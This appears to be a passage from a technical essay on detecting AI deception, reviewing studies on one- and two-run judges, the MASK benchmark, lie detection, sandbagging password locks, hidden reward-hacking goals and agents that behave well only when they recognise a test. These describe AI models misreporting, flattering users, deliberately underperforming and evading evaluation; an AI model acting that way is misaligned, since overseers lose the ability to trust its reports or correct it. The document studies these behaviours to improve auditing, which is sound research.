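HyperLTL can't express common knowledge in general. If the agent and the developer see exactly the same things, whatever either of them knows is common knowledge. So if HyperLTL could express common knowledge, it could also express the formula about the hearer who sees nothing, which it can't. Nesting knowledge operators doesn't express common knowledge either, because each operator adds only one level of "knows that", and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

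Second-order HyperLTL adds quantifiers over sets of runs, so it can define common knowledge directly. The definition uses the smallest set that contains the actual run and, for each run in the set, every other run that has looked the same so far to either party. A statement is common knowledge if it is true on every run in this set.

But no algorithm can check every formula of such a logic, even on finite-state systems. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove this for a variant of HyperQPTL that can mark each run separately and so pick out a set of runs. They let each run represent one configuration of a simple computer with two counters. A formula can then require a finite set of runs that includes the computer's starting configuration, a halting configuration, and the predecessor of every configuration in the set except the first. Such a set exists exactly when the computer halts, which no algorithm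 can decide for every program. The same argument works for second-order HyperLTL. But it uses arbitrary sets of runs, and common knowledge needs only the smallest set of a particular kind, so the argument does not by itself show how hard common knowledge is to check.

People use conventions without working through endless levels of knowledge. An engineer who is satisfied with three or four levels can write them as nested knowledge operators and translate them into a HyperQPTL formula, which an algorithm can check on a finite-state model.

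## What experiments with one run, two runs and many runs show

No rule on single traces captures non-deception, but one trace can still be good evidence. An auditor who sees that an agent reported a "pass" when the log shows a failure has reason to suspect the agent, even if some innocent system could have left the same trace. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how much a judge can learn from one run and how much a second run adds.

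### The most that one run can show

Suppose an auditor receives one trace and has to decide whether it came from an innocent system or a guilty one. Xu scores her by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of innocent traces she approves and the share of guilty traces she blocks. Guessing earns 50%. No judge can do better than

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance between the two systems' distributions of traces. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of traces. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the systems never produce the same trace.

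Suppose that tests fail in 20% of sessions and approval is at stake in half of those sessions. The stakes-driven agent then writes a false "pass" in 10% of all sessions, the truthful agent never does, and they otherwise behave alike. TV is therefore 0.1, and no judge can exceed 55% accuracy. An auditor reaches this limit if she blocks a trace only when "pass" follows a failed log. She approves all of the truthful agent's traces and blocks 10% of the stakes-driven agent's, for an average of 55%.

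Let A be the set of traces that the judge approves, and let P₀ and P₁ be the innocent and guilty distributions. The judge's balanced accuracy is 1/2 + (P₀(A) − P₁(A))/2. TV is the largest value that the difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take, so no judge, however skilled, can exceed 1/2 + TV/2. If the forgotten template and the stakes-driven agent both work only where approval is at stake, their distributions are identical, and even the best possible judge scores 50%.

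This limit differs from the closure argument, which is about what a trace can prove. Two agents can have the same set of possible traces and still be easy to tell apart if one writes a false "pass" in 1% of its sessions and the other does so in 90%.

Language models that act as judges fall well short of the limit. In Xu's main experiment, an assistant serves several customers and may leak one customer's data to another. The judge sees a user's request for a personal detail and the assistant's answer. Xu sets TV by choosing which values can leak. If the leaked value comes from the same list as the user's own, TV is 0. If it is always the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, TV is 1, and a 20-line program that checks the value against a list scores 100%. Nine language models averaged only 60.9% when TV was 1. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check whether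 the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%, but made no real difference when TV was 0. Yang and colleagues' detector for unfaithful reports improved similarly when they gave it a list of common discrepancies.

### A second run, imagined and executed

Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy. Someone states a view on a claim, and an assistant says whether the claim is true. An honest assistant gives the true answer, while a sycophantic one agrees with the asker. Xu kept only runs in which the verdict agrees with the asker, so both assistants leave the same transcript and the total variation distance (TV) is 0. In the second run, the asker takes the opposite view. The honest assistant keeps its verdict and now disagrees with the asker, while the sycophantic one changes its verdict to agree.

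Seven models judged 40 claims. The last column gives the results for the data leaks.

| What the judge has | Sycophancy | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| one run, with instructions to imagine the second | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| two executed runs | 80.6% | 65.8% |
| two executed runs and a rule for comparing them | 83.9% | 90.0% |

The first row's result follows from the construction, so it understates what a single run shows in ordinary use. If half of all askers are wrong, an honest assistant contradicts that half, while a sycophantic one contradicts nobody. TV is then 0.5, and a judge who blocked every verdict that agrees with the asker would score 75%.

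The second row shows that the judges were bad at working out what the agent would have done in the other run. In the leak experiment, Xu had them write down the answer they imagined for that run. It matched the real answer 1.2% of the time, although a random guess among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. The judges mostly repeated the value they had already seen. Longer transcripts didn't help. With one run, the judges stayed at about 50% whether the session had 2 turns or 64.

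A more detailed record of one run can replace a second run if the missing information is a plain fact. When Xu gave six models the customer's true stored value and a rule for using it, all six scored 100%. With the value but not the rule, they averaged 68.2%, so a judge needs both the fact and a rule for using it.

The averages for two runs hide large differences between judges. With both runs and the rule, scores on sycophancy ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but only 50% on sycophancy. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). Xu concludes that an auditor has to test a judge on the specific property she wants it to check.

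Xu acknowledges substantial limitations. The conversations are synthetic, only two properties were measured, and a different prompt might change the results a lot. The models are also well behind current ones, although the limit on one-run judges applies to any model. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a judge could guess without understanding anything. Two language models certified that version without noticing the flaw, and fixing it overturned three findings. Xu also notes that a system that detects the second run can behave well during it.

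### The cost of randomness

In the sycophancy experiment, each input has one output. When an agent samples its words, the auditor has to compare two distributions of reports. Xu proves that if both conditions can produce the same outputs, the auditor can't be certain of a difference after any finite number of runs. To detect a difference of size ε with a fixed error rate, the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² runs in each condition.

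For example, suppose that after a failed log an agent reports "pass" in 50% of runs with nothing at stake and in 60% with approval at stake, so ε is 0.1. The auditor runs each condition many times and concludes that the stakes matter if the second rate is more than 5 points above the first. By the normal approximation, she needs about 540 runs per condition to keep false positives and false negatives at 5% each. If the true difference were 1 point and her threshold half a point, she would need about 54,000. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. If an agent reports a false "pass" in 90% of runs with approval at stake and 0.1% otherwise, a single pair of runs, one from each condition, will reveal the difference about nine times in ten.

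She also has to decide what to compare, which is the same problem as with the content label. In one of Xu's tests, a leak could appear either in the requested value or in a passing remark. Judges who compared only the requested value found 99.7% of the leaks there but only 1.4% of those in the remark. Judges who compared everything found 90.4% of the leaks in the remark, but they also flagged 75.7% of the clean sessions. Under simplifying assumptions, Xu proves that as the number of places where a leak could appear grows, the best achievable accuracy falls towards 50%, no matter which places the judge compares.

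### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses two runs to test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, and another asks about the same fact neutrally. If the two answers conflict, the model counts as having lied. This test is close to the rule of indifference to stakes, where the evidence is what the model learned in training and the stakes are the reason to say something false.

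Each of the 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt, which people wrote by hand and which might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and don't count a lie.
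3. A language model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results.

Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdict agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases.

The experiment covered 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. In the main comparison, no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, since models often evaded the question. Models with more training compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but lower honesty scores (−59.9%). This suggests that greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a model more honest, although the rates are weak evidence about current models.

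A third run supports the benchmark's verdicts. After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues took it out of its role and asked whether it had told the truth. Excluding evasions, its replies agreed with the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

A model that gives the same false answer in both runs passes the honesty test, just as the always-pass speaker satisfies indifference. Ren and colleagues score accuracy separately, so such an answer lowers the model's accuracy score but not its honesty score. They also count only explicit falsehoods, so the benchmark does not detect paltering, and they assume from the scenario that the model intends to mislead, without testing for that intent.

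The two runs are also hard to compare because the pressure prompt usually changes more than the stakes, giving the model a role and an audience as well. Ren and colleagues try to limit these differences by leaving out obvious fiction, where a false statement might deceive nobody. They also leave out prompts that claim new evidence, because the two runs would then have different evidence and the model might change its belief.

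*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses the benchmark and lists its six kinds of pressure prompt. In one kind, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The transcript already contains what the model knows, so one run is enough and no neutral question is needed. The test log exposed the fresh-log agent for the same reason.

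### Models made to lie

A neutral question reveals what a model believes only if the model answers honestly. For the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues therefore collected five settings in which they had some evidence of what the model knew.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | picks wrong multiple-choice answers when the user seems to plan harm | it picks the right answers to neutral versions |
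| Password lock | solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | it solves them with the password |
| Secret instruction | obeys instructions written in a cipher but denies knowing of them | it obeys them |
| Hidden goal | exploits flaws in the systems that score its answers, and hides this aim | it sometimes reveals the aim under unusual prompts |
| MASK | says false things under pressure | it answers correctly without pressure |

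Ordinary Claude models behave this way in the first and last settings, and Wang and colleagues used specially trained models in the other three. The evidence is strongest for the secret instruction, since a model can't follow an instruction it can't read. It is weaker for the password lock, where bad answers are the default and the model may believe them. Wang and colleagues asked the password-locked model to write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues admit they couldn't always be confident of their labels, even in these artificial settings.

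They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, with no condition about intent. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model writes "Toronto", it has lied in this sense without deceiving anyone. The settings therefore test whether the model disbelieves what it says, which is one part of deception.

On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues raised this rate to 52% by training the models on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception. Adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%.

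To detect lies, the researchers started a new conversation with each model, showed it its own transcript and asked whether the transcript contained false statements. This separated lies from honest statements with an average area under the curve of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. With the honesty training and prompts, the average reached 0.88. On MASK, detection reached 0.95 without the speaker's written reasoning and 0.96 with it.

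These detectors read one transcript at a time, yet they did far better than Xu's one-run judges. The two results are compatible because Xu deliberately chose identical runs. In Wang and colleagues' settings, a false statement looks different from a true one to a judge who knows the facts, so TV is well above 0.

Repetition helped in a different way from Xu's comparisons. Wang and colleagues gave an honesty prompt to the model with the hidden goal. It answered honestly at least once in four attempts about as often as a specially trained version did in one attempt. An auditor who can check a confession needs only one, so she doesn't have to estimate how often the model confesses.

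None of the trained models had learned to defend its lies in other conversations, which is probably why asking them worked so well. A model that maintained its lies in every conversation would be a much harder test.

### Models that recognise a test

Large collections of runs can reveal things that no single run does. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe a user who asks for a program that encrypts files in one conversation and for a web page demanding payment in another. Each request looks harmless, but together they make ransomware. Their program groups similar traces and has an agent search the groups. On the hardest set of biological misuse cases, a judge that read one trace at a time had an average precision near 0, while their program reached a still low 0.142 with one model. They also examined 364 runs from the top entry on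 a public coding-agent ranking and found that its developers had hidden correct answers in files the agent could read. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model dropped the entry from first place to fourteenth.

But more runs help only if some of them include the behaviour being tested for. Suppose the stakes-driven agent reports truthfully whenever a session looks like a test. An auditor who varies the stakes in such sessions will get the same honest report however many she runs.

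Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The agent's behaviour may depend on a signal that correlates with being tested.
- There are two different hypotheses about the agent that predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

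If both hypotheses predict the same actions in every tested situation, they assign the same probability to every set of results, so no decision rule based on those results can identify the true hypothesis better than chance. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. It extends the TV = 0 case from a single run to everything the evaluator sees.

The theorem follows almost entirely from its third assumption, which is already that the tests can't separate the two hypotheses. The second assumption explains how an agent could come to satisfy the third. So the theorem is sound, but it doesn't show how often real agents are like this.

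In one of Santos-Grueiro's two examples, agents in a simulated grid cross a bridge over lava, and every test layout has visible guardrails. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes it only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

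In the second example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output one label for prompts presented as an evaluation and another for prompts presented as ordinary use. With the exact prompts from training, it chose the intended label every time. With reworded prompts, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and about two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The example proves that such a switch can exist, and Santos-Grueiro claims no more than that. But an auditor who varied the wording of her prompts would quickly have noticed a problem.

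The same paper contains a result that favours the auditor. If an agent's actions depend on whether it is being tested only through what it observes, the total variation distance V between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use satisfies

V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the information that its observations carry about which of the two it is in. A test that looks exactly like ordinary use has I = 0, so the agent can't behave differently in it. The square root makes this a demanding standard, though. Even 0.005 units of information, or about 0.007 bits, leave room for a difference of 0.1.

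Santos-Grueiro concludes only that passing a test doesn't show that an agent is honest, not that testing is useless or that an agent which passes is deceptive. If a pair of runs shows that changing the stakes changes an agent's report, that is evidence against the agent's honesty, whether or not it recognises tests.

### Inferring values from behaviour

*Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a University of Idaho dissertation, tests a version of the idea that an observer can learn what an agent believes by watching it for long enough. A Llama model played a text-based adventure game in 36 roles, each combining one of four motivations, such as gaining wealth or avoiding risk, with one of nine "belief systems". These come from Dungeons & Dragons and range from lawful good to chaotic evil, so they are closer to values than to factual beliefs such as "the code passes".

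Classifiers trained on the agents' behaviour identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. They identified the belief system 49% of the time according to the dissertation, and 34.0% according to *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025), a revised paper on the same project. Random guessing among the nine belief systems would be right 11% of the time. In the revised paper's data, behaviour provided 1.95 of the 2.00 bits needed to specify the motivation but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify the belief system. Many actions fit several belief systems. For example, an agent might help a stranger out of kindness or because it expects a favour in return.

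This is suggestive, but it can't show that values are hidden in general. The Llama model often behaved decently even in evil roles, which Starace and Soule attribute to its safety training. If two roles lead to the same actions, no classifier can tell them apart from those actions. Part of the gap also came from the classifier, since an older type of network reached only 24% on the same task. Starace and Soule leave open whether a better classifier would exceed 34%. Their classifiers also did worse on behaviour from other language models.

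In the dissertation's other experiment, which bears more directly on reports, an adversary used its guesses about an agent's role to mislead that agent. The share of games in which the agent performed well fell from 71.6% to 57.8%. In 88.5% of the successful deceptions, the adversary used true statements and selective emphasis, so checking whether its statements were true would not have exposed the deception.

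### Inner evidence or better interventions

Santos-Grueiro argues that the solution is to look inside the model. If the auditor also records the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, two agents that act alike in every test may still look different. In Xu's terms, adding activations to the record can raise TV above 0. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that today's tools are good enough for this.

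Wang and colleagues' results with such tools are mixed. Earlier work had reported an area under the curve of 0.964 for detecting deception in a Llama model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The closest replication on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 0.696, and the best variant in a follow-up reached 0.816. Probes did poorly on the model with the hidden goal. But on the harm-pressure questions, Wang and colleagues identified every lie using a single internal feature that represents "correct multiple-choice answer". Auditors often won't know which feature to read, but when they do, internal evidence can apparently be excellent.

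Even complete records of a speaker's internal computation can't always reveal its intent, because training may have reduced two war-game speakers with different motives to the same lookup table.

The other reply is that behaviour under intervention is enough. The theorem holds the set of tested situations fixed, but an auditor can keep adding new ones. She can reword the cues that might reveal a test, or replay a real session with only the stakes changed. The bound on V gives her a target, and Xu's results show that executing a second run achieves something that thinking about the first run cannot. But she can't easily check whether the agent notices a difference between her replay and a real session. Even if the agent passes many tests, a cue she never varied might still control its reports.

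So far, behavioural methods have worked better in practice. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, asking models about their statements and training them to be honest beat both probes and attempts to adjust activations. But the models tested would often recognise their own lies in a new conversation. Santos-Grueiro's argument is about models that reveal no deception in any test the auditor runs, so this evidence doesn't show that behavioural methods are enough for such models.

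An experiment could test whether outputs alone are enough to identify a given kind of liar. Researchers would train pairs of models in which one model always reports honestly, while the other reports honestly when it recognises a test and otherwise lies consistently across conversations. Both models must be able to recognise tests, or an auditor could find the liar by detecting that ability. One team of auditors may send any inputs as often as it likes but sees only the outputs, while a second team also sees the activations. Neither team knows which model is which or receives examples of the lies.

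If the second team identifies the liars and the first stays near 50%, auditors need evidence from inside the model. If the first team does as well with similar effort, interventions are enough for liars of that kind. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with models that learned to lie in ordinary training, because lying that someone trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to detect than lying that nobody intended.
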